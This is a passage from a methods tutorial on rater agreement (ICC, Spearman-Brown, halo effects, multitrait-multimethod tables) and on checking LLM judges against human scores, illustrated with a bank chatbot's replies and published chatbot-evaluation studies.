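Like kappa, the ICC falls when the replies are all about equally good. Suppose severity and noise together add a variance of 0.25, so a single score is typically off by about half a point. If the bank tests the raters on replies ranging from dreadful to excellent, whose quality has a variance of 1.0, the ICC is 1.0 ÷ 1.25 = 0.80. If it tests the same raters on replies that are nearly all good, with a variance of 0.05, the ICC is 0.05 ÷ 0.30 = 0.17. The raters are equally accurate in both tests, but in the second the differences between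 replies are much smaller than the raters' errors.

The low ICC is correct for that sample, because the scores don't reliably distinguish those replies. But it doesn't show that the raters are careless or that the rubric has failed. The bank can check this by calculating the average gap, in points, between two raters' scores. If the ICC is low but the average gap is only 0.3 points, the replies are probably too similar, whereas a gap of 1.5 points means the raters disagree substantially.

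Conversely, a researcher could raise the ICC by adding a few replies of gibberish, which everyone would score 1. The sample therefore needs to resemble the replies that the scores will be used to tell apart. If the bank adds bad replies, it should report the agreement with and without them.

### One rater or the average of a panel

The average of several raters' scores is more reliable than one rater's score because some of their errors cancel out. In their study of kidney disease advice, Yu and colleagues report the reliability of both for every score except the safety verdicts. They asked six chatbots 42 questions each. After a training session and a practice round, five clinicians each scored all 252 replies independently, and the researchers kept the differences between their scores instead of settling on a joint score.

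| Score | ICC for one rater | ICC for the mean of five |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy (1 to 5) | 0.552 | 0.860 |
| Accuracy (1 to 5) | 0.647 | 0.902 |
| Overall quality (1 to 5) | 0.678 | 0.913 |
| DISCERN, a 16-item questionnaire on health information | 0.841 | 0.963 |
| Four yes/no checks, such as whether the reply names its sources | 0.850 | 0.966 |

Raters agreed least on empathy and most on the DISCERN questionnaire and the four checks. Agreement on DISCERN may be higher partly because its score adds up 16 items, which evens out slips on individual items. The checks have far fewer items, so their high agreement more likely reflects how easy it is to see whether a reply contains a date or a reference.

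The two columns are linked by the Spearman-Brown formula. If r is the ICC for one rater, the ICC for the mean of k raters is:

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For empathy this gives 5 × 0.552 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.552) = 2.76 ÷ 3.208 = 0.860, which matches the table. Averaging over five raters divides the variance from severity and noise by five but leaves the real differences between replies unchanged.

Turned round, the formula gives the number of raters needed to reach a target reliability R:

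k = R × (1 − r) ÷ (r × (1 − R))

To reach a reliability of 0.80 for empathy, the researchers would need 0.80 × 0.448 ÷ (0.552 × 0.20) = 3.2 raters, or four after rounding up. To reach 0.90, they would need 7.3, or eight. Each extra rater adds less than the one before, so doubling the panel from four to eight only raises reliability from 0.83 to 0.91.

The starting figure is an estimate, and the 95% interval for the reliability of one rater's empathy scores ran from 0.496 to 0.608. At the lower end, reaching a reliability of 0.80 takes five raters instead of four, so the bank should plan for five if its budget allows. Geijer and colleagues cite advice to use at least 30 varied items and three raters for an ICC, which is a reasonable size for a pilot.

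The formula assumes that additional raters are like the first ones and make independent errors. Adding raters doesn't correct a mistake they all share.

A large panel can also make weak agreement look excellent. In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, one group of 265 people rated six items for accuracy. The ICC was only 0.31 for one person but 0.99 for the group's average, so the average was very stable even though one person's score was a poor guide to it. Similarly, 0.860 is the right figure for the average empathy scores in the kidney study, but a hospital that later asks a single kidney specialist to check replies should expect a figure closer to 0.552.

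### Three dimensions scored by the same surgeons

Raters who agree on one dimension may disagree on another. For *Evaluating the Competence of AI Chatbots in Answering Patient-Oriented Frequently Asked Questions* (Yüceer-Çetiner, Kazan and colleagues, 2025), three surgeons scored 60 replies from three chatbots to questions in Turkish about corrective jaw surgery.

| Score | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
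| Clinical appropriateness (yes or no) | Fleiss' kappa | 0.931 |
| Empathy (1 to 5) | ICC | 0.641 |
| Overall quality (1 to 5) | ICC | 0.338 |

To rate "clinical appropriateness", the surgeons only had to say whether the reply suitably advised the patient to see a professional, and that advice is usually easy to spot. The chatbots also differed greatly, with each surgeon answering "yes" for 95% of Gemini's replies but only 15% to 20% of GPT-4's. About 60% of all the answers were "yes", so the sample had plenty of both answers, like the mixed sample at the beginning.

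The surgeons agreed least on overall quality. This single score covered quality, accuracy and comprehensiveness, which the surgeons may have weighted differently. The scores were also close together, with reported ranges of 3 to 5 for two chatbots and 3 to 4 for the third. Both problems lower the ICC, and the published figures don't show which mattered more. Empathy scores had a somewhat wider range, from 2 to 5, and better agreement.

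The paper does not state which form of ICC it used, but the confidence interval for quality, from 0.178 to 0.502, is consistent with an ICC for a single rater. If so, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the surgeons' average scores a reliability of 0.84 for empathy and 0.61 for quality. Three surgeons were then enough to reach 0.80 for empathy, but quality would have required eight surgeons.

Comparing the chatbots' average scores is more reliable than comparing two individual replies, because each average covers 20 replies and many of the random errors cancel out. Averaging would not remove the effect of a surgeon's preference for one chatbot's style, because it would shift the scores of all 20 replies in the same direction.

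### Mostly positive ratings with an ICC below zero

In the emergency-care study by Gerhardinger, Straub and colleagues (2026), *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients*, clinicians rated chatbot advice on when to go to hospital. About 72% of their ratings for "empathy and professionalism" were positive, yet the ICC, which measures agreement between raters, was −0.175.

The researchers asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini 15 questions, such as whether a head injury needs a hospital visit. Eight clinicians, who did not know which chatbot had written which reply, chose the best of the three replies to each question and graded each reply on a four-point scale. For each question, they also rated how far they agreed with four statements on a scale from 1 to 5, giving each statement a single rating that covered all three replies.

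| Statement about | Positive ratings | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 65% | 0.021 |
| Empathy and professionalism | 72% | −0.175 |
| Clarity | 79% | −0.180 |
| Length and detail | 71% | 0.054 |

An ICC estimates a share of variance, which can't be negative. Liljequist and colleagues explain that a negative ICC is a poor estimate, which can occur by chance, especially in a small sample. Gerhardinger and colleagues instead interpret the negative values as agreement below chance, perhaps because the clinicians understood the qualities differently.

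The paper doesn't specify which ICC it used. If eight raters score everything, the ICC for one rater can hardly fall below −1/7, or about −0.14, so the reported −0.175 must be the ICC for the average of the panel. The Spearman-Brown formula converts this to about −0.02 for one rater, which is effectively zero.

Agreement could have been zero for several reasons. It was just as low for clarity, which is much closer to a single quality, so the main reason can't be that the statement puts two qualities in one item.

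A lack of real differences fits all four results better. The researchers had told every chatbot to be concise, clear and empathetic and to stay under 150 words. The clinicians then gave one rating to three replies at a time, so two warm replies could offset a cold one from another chatbot. The ICC could therefore reflect only differences between questions in the overall quality of their replies.

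Similar replies are only part of the explanation, because the clinicians did not all give the same ratings. If all eight answered every question, there were 120 ratings for empathy and professionalism, of which about 34 were neutral or negative. Four questions received only positive ratings, so the other 11 averaged about three neutral or negative ratings each, out of eight. Some clinicians may have been stricter throughout or had different ideas of what counts as empathetic. The paper mentions no training or practice round that might have brought their ratings closer together. Comparing the clinicians' average scores would show whether some were stricter than others.

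The estimate is very uncertain because there were few questions. A rough 95% interval for the panel's ICC runs from −1.4 to 0.5. Even the upper limit corresponds to an ICC of only about 0.11 for one rater, so the study still rules out good agreement between individual clinicians about which questions got the better replies.

The 72% is still a fair summary of what these eight people thought of the replies as a whole. But the ratings don't show which questions the chatbots handled with more empathy or, because the clinicians rated all three chatbots together, which chatbot was more professional. The obvious improvement would have been to give each reply its own scores for empathy and professionalism.

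A study of advice about an antidepressant had a similar result. Hish, Nagendran and Compton (2026), in *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions*, asked ten psychiatrists to rate replies from two chatbots on a three-point scale. They rated about 84% of each chatbot's replies safe, and rated 72% of one chatbot's replies and 79% of the other's accurate. Agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.110. W runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similarly raters rank items, but ten raters ranking at random would average about 0.10. A W of 0.110 means that the correlation between any two psychiatrists' rankings was, on average, about 0.01.

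The researchers call this "slight agreement" and report a p-value below 0.001, which shows only that the agreement was probably not zero. With three points on the scale and most ratings at the top, the psychiatrists had little room to rank the replies differently. The single W also doesn't show whether they agreed more about safety than about completeness.

### Missing and pooled figures

Some studies don't report how far their raters agreed. Jafarnia, Haff and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, Empathy, and Readability of AI Chatbot Responses to the Survivorship Needs*, had two physicians score the quality of 75 replies about melanoma, while two medical students scored empathy. The researchers averaged each pair's scores and left out agreement statistics, arguing that estimates from only two raters could be unstable and misleading.

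They are right that two raters can't represent all physicians or students, but readers still need to know whether these two agreed, because an average of 3 could come from two 3s or from a 1 and a 5. A confidence interval would have shown how uncertain the ICC was. With 75 unrelated replies and an ICC of 0.5, the interval would run from roughly 0.3 to 0.7. The real interval would probably be wider, because the 75 replies answered only five questions.

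Other studies report a single agreement figure for several measures. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Information quality, readability, and empathy of AI-generated public mental health information*, had two psychiatrists score 384 replies with several questionnaires and an empathy scale. They report 79.82% agreement and a mean ICC of 0.808 across all of these. Agreement on empathy could still be poor with a mean that high. In the jaw surgery study, the mean of the ICCs for empathy and quality would be 0.49, which describes neither. Wang, Ma and colleagues also had two people without medical training score empathy, and they draw conclusions from how these scores differed from the psychiatrists', but they give no agreement figure for the two untrained raters.

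Wang and colleagues rightly calculated agreement before the psychiatrists discussed their differences. Agreement calculated afterwards would probably have been higher, as it was for the experts in *SummEval*.

### Labels such as "good" and what to report instead

Many researchers describe their coefficients in words. The best-known labels for kappa come from Landis and Koch, who called values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. They admitted that the boundaries were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*.

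Even the labels attributed to a single guideline vary. For the ICC, *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* credits Koo and Li with calling 0.5 to 0.75 moderate and 0.75 to 0.9 good. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)* credits them with calling 0.60 to 0.74 good and 0.75 or above excellent. The surgeons' ICC of 0.641 for empathy is moderate on the first scale and good on the second.

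Researchers also apply labels to statistics the labels were not made for. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) uses the Landis and Koch labels for AC1. Vach and Gerke object to this because AC1 is often much higher than kappa for the same data. In the mostly good sample, AC1 would be labelled "almost perfect" and kappa "poor".

A better test, which Liljequist and colleagues also recommend, is whether the scores are reliable enough for the decision at hand. Suppose the panel's average readability scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 points across replies and an ICC of 0.86. The typical error in one reply's average is then 0.8 × √(1 − 0.86) ≈ 0.3 points. That is small enough to distinguish a reply averaging 2 from one averaging 4, but a reply averaging 3.1 could easily have a true score below the bank's minimum of 3. An ICC of 0.86 can therefore be adequate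 for sorting replies into rough groups but not for deciding whether to block a particular reply.

Readers can judge how far raters agree only if they know which statistic the researchers used. *A critical analysis of test-retest reliability in instrument validation studies* counts ten ways to calculate an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) and warns that the choice can greatly change the result. None of the reviewed studies that used the ICC reported which version they had chosen.

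The bank could report its results for readability like this, with invented figures:

> Five customers independently scored 60 replies from 1 to 5, with no scores missing. The replies' average scores ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. The absolute-agreement ICC, calculated before any discussion, was 0.55 for a single customer's scores (95% interval 0.43 to 0.66) and 0.86 for the average of all five. On average, two customers' scores for the same reply differed by 0.7 points.

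It should include a similar paragraph for professionalism and another for user-friendliness, and publish the raw scores so that others can calculate a different statistic. For a pass/fail check, it should print the full table of counts. The counts for the mostly good sample, for example, would show that the raters never failed the same reply.

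## Testing whether the scores measure different things

Raters can agree closely on all three dimensions even when each of them is scoring the same overall impression three times. Suppose every customer on the bank's panel likes reply B and gives it three 5s, and dislikes reply A and gives it three 2s. The customers would agree perfectly, but the bank would learn no more than it would from one overall score. It would no longer see that A needs simpler words and B needs a more serious tone.

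### How one impression spreads

Research on the halo effect goes back to 1920, when the psychologist Edward Thorndike studied officers' ratings of their men. The ratings for intelligence, physique, leadership and character were more strongly correlated than he thought the qualities themselves could be.

A 1977 experiment by Nisbett and Wilson isolated the effect. Students watched a filmed interview with a lecturer, who acted warmly in one version and coldly in the other. Those who saw the warm version also found his looks, mannerisms and accent more appealing, although he was the same man with the same accent in both.

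The tone of a reply can also affect how accurately people judge it. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to write some replies in an assertive tone and others in a cautious one. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error. The crowdworkers missed some factual errors overall, but missed more in the assertive replies. They also thought the cautious replies contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

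The researchers admit that their own checks were not strictly unbiased, but another of their experiments supports the same conclusion without relying on those checks. They showed crowdworkers some replies that the model had written to a different request. Such replies deserve lower marks for relevance, but they are no more likely than others to contain contradictions or factual errors. The crowdworkers marked them down for both anyway. They did not mark them down for repetition or formatting, so the bad impression affected only some of the other scores.

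Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, attribute this kind of mistake to the halo effect. Text that is easy to read feels true, so raters confuse fluency with accuracy. Of 19 papers they sampled from leading medical journals, nine measured correctness and completeness with rating scales that depend on such feelings. Similarly, the bank's customers may well give a high accuracy score to a version of reply C that sends them to the wrong menu, because it reads so smoothly.

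### Why a high correlation does not prove halo

Readability and user-friendliness scores might correlate at 0.7 because of a halo effect, or because more readable replies really are more user-friendly. For example, a chatbot that correctly identifies the customer's problem can both explain it simply and name the right button to click.

The choice of replies also affects the correlation. Suppose half the replies are broken and average 2 on both dimensions, while the other half are fine and average 4. Within each half, the two scores are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 0.5. The difference between the halves adds 1 to each score's variance and 1 to their covariance. The correlation is therefore 1 ÷ 1.5 = 0.67, and it would drop to zero if the bank removed the broken replies.

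The bank can look for halo in the scores it already has. It correlates one customer's readability scores with the same customer's professionalism scores, and then with another customer's professionalism scores for the same replies. Real differences between replies raise both correlations, but one customer's liking for a reply raises only the first. If the first correlation is 0.60 and the second is 0.35, halo accounts for at least about 0.25 of the first. It could account for more, because an impression that all customers share, such as delight at B's cheerfulness, raises both correlations.

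A more elaborate method accounts for the general quality of each text before looking for halo. Sunkavalli (2026) used it on student essays in *LLM Judges as Raters*. Trained human raters' scores on the separate dimensions correlated at 0.54 to 0.74, but Sunkavalli doesn't take this alone as evidence of halo. The method uses a statistical model to predict each score from the essay's quality, the rater's severity and the difficulty of the dimension, then subtracts the prediction from the actual score to get a residual. If the model predicts that a rater will give reply C a 4, a 4 and a 3, and the rater gives it a 5, a 5 and a 4, all three residuals are +1. Residuals that keep rising and falling together suggest halo.

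A serious weakness of this method is that the result depends on which other raters are in the model. The same human raters had residual correlations of 0.00 to 0.26 when the model covered only humans, and 0.36 to 0.59 when it also included LLM judges. This is probably because the model estimates an essay's quality from all the raters' scores. An impression shared by the two human raters counts as quality when they are the only raters, but as halo once eleven LLM judges outnumber them. Sunkavalli concludes that halo figures from different studies are not comparable.

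### Correlations and factor analysis

Correlations between dimensions are still the place to start, provided the bank allows for two things that distort them.

Noise makes scores look more distinct than they are. Raters who click at random produce three scores that hardly correlate. The standard correction divides the correlation between two scores by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If two scores correlate at 0.50 and have reliabilities of 0.60 and 0.55, the corrected correlation is 0.50 ÷ √(0.60 × 0.55) = 0.87, so the two dimensions are much closer than they seemed. The correction assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated, so the two scores should come from different raters.

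Scores look more alike when they are calculated from some of the same data. Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, scored seven models on four benchmarks for six qualities of reasoning. Only 6 of the 15 pairs of qualities correlated below 0.50, their limit for calling two qualities distinct. Some of the overlap comes from how the scores are calculated. The robustness score, for example, covers only the questions that the model had already answered correctly, so it depends on the correctness score. One quality, whether neighbouring steps in the reasoning contradict each other, had no significant correlation with any other, but with only 28 observations, even a correlation of 0.35 would not have been significant.

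Factor analysis estimates the smallest number of underlying qualities, or factors, that could produce a set of correlations. A score's correlation with a factor is called its loading. If there is only one factor, the correlation between two scores equals the product of their loadings. Three scores that all correlate at 0.80 would each have a loading of √0.80, or about 0.89, and the factor would account for 80% of the variance in each.

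The bank can't use factor analysis on just three scores to test whether they need more than one factor. A single factor would almost always fit perfectly, because three loadings would be chosen to match only three correlations. The bank needs several items for each dimension. With three items per dimension, there are nine items and 36 correlations, and it can compare how well one factor and three factors reproduce them. Factor analysis is called confirmatory when the researcher decides in advance which items belong to which factor.

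A good fit does not show that a model's factors measure the traits they are named for. *Automatic Item Generation for Personality Situational Judgment Tests with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a personality test with questions generated by a language model. A five-factor model fitted this test better than it fitted an established questionnaire on every index but one. But the new test's compliance scores correlated at only 0.36 with the questionnaire's compliance scores, and more strongly with its scores for gregariousness and openness to ideas. This made "compliance" a doubtful name for what the new items measured, and the researchers could see the problem only because they had a second measure of the same trait.

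### Crossing the dimensions with the methods

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned such comparisons into a general test. They measured every dimension by every method and put the correlations between the scores in one table. Scores for the same dimension should correlate well across methods, which they called convergent validity, and scores for different dimensions should correlate less, which they called discriminant validity.

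The table below uses invented figures and crosses the bank's three dimensions with two methods, a human panel and an LLM judge. P stands for professionalism, R for readability and U for user-friendliness. Figures in brackets are reliabilities, and bold figures are correlations between the panel's and the judge's scores for the same dimension.

| | Panel P | Panel R | Panel U | Judge P | Judge R | Judge U |
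|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel P | (0.85) | | | | | |
| Panel R | 0.30 | (0.86) | | | | |
| Panel U | 0.25 | 0.50 | (0.84) | | | |
| Judge P | **0.50** | 0.46 | 0.44 | (0.95) | | |
| Judge R | 0.42 | **0.60** | 0.53 | 0.80 | (0.95) | |
| Judge U | 0.40 | 0.52 | **0.55** | 0.80 | 0.80 | (0.95) |

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) gives Campbell and Fiske's rules for reading such a table. The reliabilities should be the highest figures, and they are here. The bold figures should be reasonably high, and 0.50 to 0.60 is passable. Each bold figure should also exceed the other panel-judge correlations in its row and column. The readability figure of 0.60 exceeds the others in its row and column (0.42, 0.53, 0.46 and 0.52), and the other two bold figures also exceed theirs.

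The judge's scores fail the last rule, which is that a bold figure should exceed the correlations between different dimensions scored by the same method. The panel's scores pass, because the highest correlation between two of its dimensions is 0.50 and both bold figures for those dimensions are higher. But the judge's three scores correlate at 0.80 with one another. Its readability score shares 64% of its variance (0.80²) with its professionalism score and only 36% (0.60²) with the panel's readability score, so the judge's professionalism score is the better predictor of its readability score.

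Using three scores therefore adds very little over using a single mark. If the bank replaced them with their mean, that mean would correlate with the panel's ratings at 0.47 for professionalism, 0.57 for readability and 0.54 for user-friendliness. These correlations are only 0.01 to 0.03 lower than those for the separate scores.

The replies themselves can't explain the 0.80 correlation between the dimensions, since the panel scored the same replies and its correlation was only 0.50. Noise in the panel's scores can't explain the gap either, because correcting for it raises the 0.50 to only 0.59. The remaining possibility is that the panel is wrong and the dimensions really are that closely related. A third method, such as comprehension questions for readability, would help settle this.

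*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) set a stricter standard, requiring each same-trait correlation to be higher than the others in its row and column by more than 0.40 on average. For readability in the invented table, the bold figure is only 0.12 higher than the other panel-judge correlations, so it passes the less strict test narrowly. However, a gap of 0.40 may be too much to expect of qualities as closely related as readability and user-friendliness.

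Researchers don't run this test on most LLM judges. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable*, they have concentrated on whether a judge's scores agree with human scores and whether its output looks plausible. A paper that followed this practice would report the three bold figures and leave out the 0.80s.

### Judges, experts and crowdworkers on four criteria

Older LLM judges were even worse than the invented one at scoring different qualities separately. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) asked GPT-4 to score the summaries in *SummEval* for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance in a single answer. Its scores for coherence and consistency correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the human scores. The real gap may be somewhat smaller, because people gave most of the summaries a 4 or 5 for consistency, and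 scores that vary so little tend to correlate less.

A model writes its scores one after another, with the earlier ones as input, so the first score may influence the rest. Stureborg and colleagues tested this by changing when the model scored coherence. GPT-3.5's agreement with the experts on coherence was 0.400 when it scored coherence first and about 0.36 when coherence came third or fourth. That drop is far too small to explain a correlation of 0.979.

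In November 2026, Haldar, Cho and colleagues analysed the same summaries in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* and found that newer models separated the criteria much better. They used Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 as judges, with a separate prompt for each criterion. They then treated the scores for two criteria as if they came from two raters and calculated Krippendorff's alpha between them. A high alpha means that summaries got much the same score on both criteria.

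| Source of the scores | Mean alpha between criteria | Lowest and highest pair | Alpha with experts on fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.05 | −0.20 and 0.52 | |
| Crowdworkers | 0.45 | 0.36 and 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.10 | −0.42 and 0.53 | −0.38 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.06 | −0.30 and 0.28 | −0.19 |

The crowdworkers' scores on the four criteria measured nearly the same thing. The experts' scores formed two pairs, coherence with relevance (alpha 0.52) and consistency with fluency (0.43), and the alphas between the pairs were slightly negative. On average, the judges distinguished between the criteria about as much as the experts did.

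Ordinary correlations would have been a cleaner test than alpha, which also falls when one criterion simply gets higher scores than another. The experts' median fluency score was 5 for 86% of the summaries, while their coherence scores varied a great deal. Some of the apparent separation between the criteria therefore reflects how easy each one was to satisfy.

The judges also grouped the criteria differently from the experts. Gemma 3's closest pair was coherence and fluency, which the experts treated as separate. Its scores for consistency and fluency had an alpha of −0.42, compared with 0.43 for the experts' scores.

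On fluency, both judges agreed with the experts less than chance would predict. Gemma 3 matched the experts' score on only 13% of the summaries and Qwen 3.5 on 25%. When they differed from the experts, the judges were usually stricter. This may be partly due to the prompt, which told the judges to penalise capitalisation errors, since all the summaries were in lower case. The judges' rankings of the summaries were closer to the experts', with modest positive correlations of 0.25 and 0.30.

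A score can therefore be distinct from the others without being accurate. For example, a judge that scored fluency by counting commas would separate it from coherence but would not measure fluency accurately. Haldar and colleagues also found that the judges' internal activity contained better information than their scores. A simple statistical model trained on the experts' scores used that activity to predict fluency on new summaries, with alphas of 0.56 and 0.60.

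### Changing one quality at a time

Correlations are calculated from replies that differ in many ways at once, so the strongest test is an experiment like Nisbett and Wilson's. A researcher edits a reply to change one quality and checks that only the score for that quality changes.

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, made 18 kinds of edit to 1,000 texts, mostly with GPT-4's help. Each kind was meant to damage one quality. Forty people checked a sample, and when they had detailed definitions, their judgments of which qualities had suffered matched the researchers' expectations 94.4% of the time. GPT-3.5 then scored each text for one quality at a time. The table shows how many points it took off on average.

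| Edit | Grammar | Coherence | Simplicity | No contradiction of the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.30 | 1.22 |
| Add a fact that conflicts with the source | 2.78 | 2.91 | 2.54 | 3.68 |
| Use uncommon phrases | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| Swap the order of sentences | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

These texts lost 2.78 points for grammar, although a wrong fact need not make a sentence less grammatical. GPT-3.5's scores barely changed when sentences were in the wrong order, even when it was scoring coherence. Uncommon phrases, such as "procure a tablet" for "buy a tablet", lowered readability scores by only 0.18 points, so a bank relying on those scores could miss replies like A. GPT-4 was better at detecting the damage but even worse at leaving unrelated scores unchanged. Both models are long out of date, so these figures don't show how today's judges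 behave.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed*, an August 2026 study of whether scientific claims go further than their evidence, tests a single score in more depth. Chen and colleagues made some claims broader, for instance by extending them to a wider population or replacing a weak quantifier with a strong one. They made others more forceful by deleting a condition, removing a hedge such as "may" or adding a word such as "substantially". As a control, they changed only the style, word order, formatting or length of some claims.

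One language model wrote the edits, a model from a second family checked them, and the judges came from other families. Three people labelled all 478 edited pairs without knowing which sentence was the original. Any two of them agreed on 85% of the pairs. They confirmed that 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the claim did so, but that only 96 of the 190 edits meant to preserve it did.

Most of the rejected edits added words. The model had padded some sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim. Even after the researchers filtered out such phrases, the annotators disagreed about whether a more precise description changes a sentence's claim. The researchers dropped both kinds of padding. Anyone who tests a judge with edits will probably have to discard many of them.

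A judge that reversed its verdict after every edit would catch every real change, so the researchers compared the judges at a similar level of stability. They asked each judge for a graded score and set its pass mark so that at least 90% of its verdicts stayed the same after the style-only edits. The averages mentioned earlier, 0.945 for stability and 0.319 for response to real change, come from this comparison.

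Of the seven judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught the most real changes, at 56%, and Llama 4 Scout the fewest, at 9%. The judges caught 44.5% of the stronger quantifiers but only 21% of the missing hedges. All seven were fairly small or cheap models, so leading models may do better. Some of the misses may also be changes that a judge detected but that moved its score too little to cross the pass mark.

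The bank can combine the two designs. It takes 50 replies and makes three edited versions of each. In reply C, the first edit replaces the apology with "Oh no, what a pain!". The second replaces "a new country" with "a country where you have not used this card before". The third replaces "confirm that the payment was yours" with "tap 'Yes, that was me'". A few people check that each edit changes only the intended quality, and the LLM judge scores every version in a new conversation. The average changes might look like this, with invented figures:

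| Edit | Professionalism | Readability | User-friendliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make one sentence chatty | −1.5 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| Explain one unclear phrase | +0.1 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| Name the button to tap | 0.0 | +0.1 | +0.9 |

The readability and user-friendliness scores each change when a reply is edited to alter that quality, and hardly change when it is edited to alter the other, so the judge can distinguish between the two. But adding a chatty sentence lowers both scores by more than half a point, even though the reply is no harder to read and its steps are the same. Tone is therefore affecting all three scores. A table of correlations would have shown that the scores were related, but not that tone was the cause.

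The bank should also have the judge score the unedited replies twice. If those scores move by 0.1 on average, a change of 0.1 in the table isn't evidence that an edit had an effect. The same test works on a human panel, except that each customer should see only one version of a reply, because somebody who sees two will spot the edit and guess its purpose.

### Separating the scores or merging them

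Sharper definitions are the easiest remedy, but they seem to help people more than models. Hu and colleagues wrote definitions at several levels of detail. The more detailed ones brought human annotators closer to the expected judgments, but GPT-3.5 gave much the same scores with all of them. It apparently relied on the name of the quality and its own interpretation of that name. Telling it to consider only the stated criterion brought slight and unstable improvements. Newer models may follow definitions more closely, but the name should still be accurate in case a model relies on it, which is another reason to rename user-friendliness "ease of acting".

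Scoring one dimension at a time keeps the judge from seeing its earlier scores. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) use this as their main method in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They base the choice on the halo research that began with Thorndike and on related effects in LLM judges, for which they cite a 2025 paper by Feuer and colleagues. The method takes one request per dimension instead of one per reply, but they report that the cost rises by much less than the number of requests. In Sunkavalli's essay audit, separate requests roughly halved the halo effect.

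Scoring each quality in a separate request doesn't remove the problem entirely, because a judge still reads the whole reply each time and can form the same general impression. The judges that took points off for grammar because of a wrong fact were already scoring one quality at a time.

Human raters can score one dimension at a time. A customer scores all 60 replies for readability, then scores them for user-friendliness in a new order, preferably on another day. If the bank can afford it, different customers can score each dimension, so that one person's liking for a reply can't raise both scores. For facts, Elangovan and colleagues recommend splitting the text into single statements and checking each one, which makes a pleasant style less likely to influence the result. They point out that this does not work for a quality such as coherence, which belongs to the text as a whole.

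If readability and user-friendliness correlate at nearly 1 after correction for noise, and nobody can write an edit that changes one without changing the other, the bank should merge them. A high correlation alone is not enough, because the present chatbot may happen to write replies that are either good at both or bad at both, and the next version may write very readable replies that leave out the steps.

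In the invented table of correlations, the human panel distinguishes the three dimensions but the judge doesn't. The bank should therefore keep all three of the panel's scores and use only the mean of the judge's. It can still run the judge every night to find poor replies, but a person has to read them to find out what is wrong.

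## Checking a language-model judge against human raters

Suppose the bank has rewritten the judge's prompts so that each dimension has its own request, and the three scores no longer rise and fall together. The bank now wants to replace its human panel, which is slow and expensive, with the judge. To decide whether to do so, it needs replies that people have scored and that nobody used while building the judge.

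### Setting up the comparison

With 250 human-scored replies, the bank could use 50 to write the prompts and choose a model, 50 to correct the judge's strictness, and 150 as held-out data for the final test. The groups have to stay separate because if someone tries ten prompts on the same 50 replies and keeps the best one, its score is partly luck, which won't carry over to new replies. All the replies to one question should go into the same group. Otherwise the final test will contain near-copies of replies used to tune the prompts.

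Some judges can be ruled out before anyone compares their scores with human ratings. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, screened five judges for a chatbot that coaches dental hygiene students. They first looked for missing scores, scores outside the scale and judges that gave every reply the same score. The screening found replies that broke off before the end, and hallucinations flagged by one judge that no other judge supported. These checks need no human scores, but they can only rule judges out.

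For the judges that remain, DeShong and colleagues propose that experts grade the replies without seeing the judges' scores. A judge would pass if its agreement with the experts was statistically indistinguishable from the experts' agreement with one another. The team has not done this yet. Hardly any difference is statistically detectable in a small sample, so under this rule a bank that tested only 15 replies could approve almost any judge.

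*AltRA-Test* (2026) repeatedly draws a random sample of items and a few human scores for each, then replaces one of the human scores with the judge's. The judge passes only if there is positive evidence that agreement in the mixed groups is no worse than in the all-human groups. This is a non-inferiority test, which normally allows agreement to be slightly lower, by a margin the bank should set in advance. About 100 items are often enough.

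The method works even when different people have scored different replies, as the bank's customers may have. It extends the test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which requires the same people to score every item. Experiments with the earlier test, using six models on ten datasets, showed that models could sometimes replace people, depending on the model and the prompt.

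A judge that passes either test could fill one place on a panel. Replacing the whole panel with it is riskier, because no other scores would offset its mistakes. The bank should also test each dimension separately, since a judge could pass on average but fail on one of them.

### Correcting for noise in the human scores

A judge's correlation with human scores depends partly on how reliable the human scores are. Suppose three members of staff score the held-out replies for professionalism. Their average has a reliability of 0.64, and the judge's scores correlate with it at 0.56. Part of that average is noise, which no judge could predict. The correction that the bank used for comparing two dimensions works here too, with the panel's reliability alone:

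corrected correlation = 0.56 ÷ √0.64 = 0.56 ÷ 0.80 = 0.70

Even a perfect judge would correlate with this panel at only 0.80, so the judge's correlation of 0.56 is 70% of the maximum. This calculation does not correct for the judge's own noise, because that noise will be present in every score the bank uses.

The corrected correlation depends on an accurate reliability estimate. If the panel's true reliability is 0.80, the corrected correlation is 0.63, so underestimating the panel's reliability overstates the judge's agreement with the panel. The observed correlation is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 0.44 to 0.66 for 150 replies.

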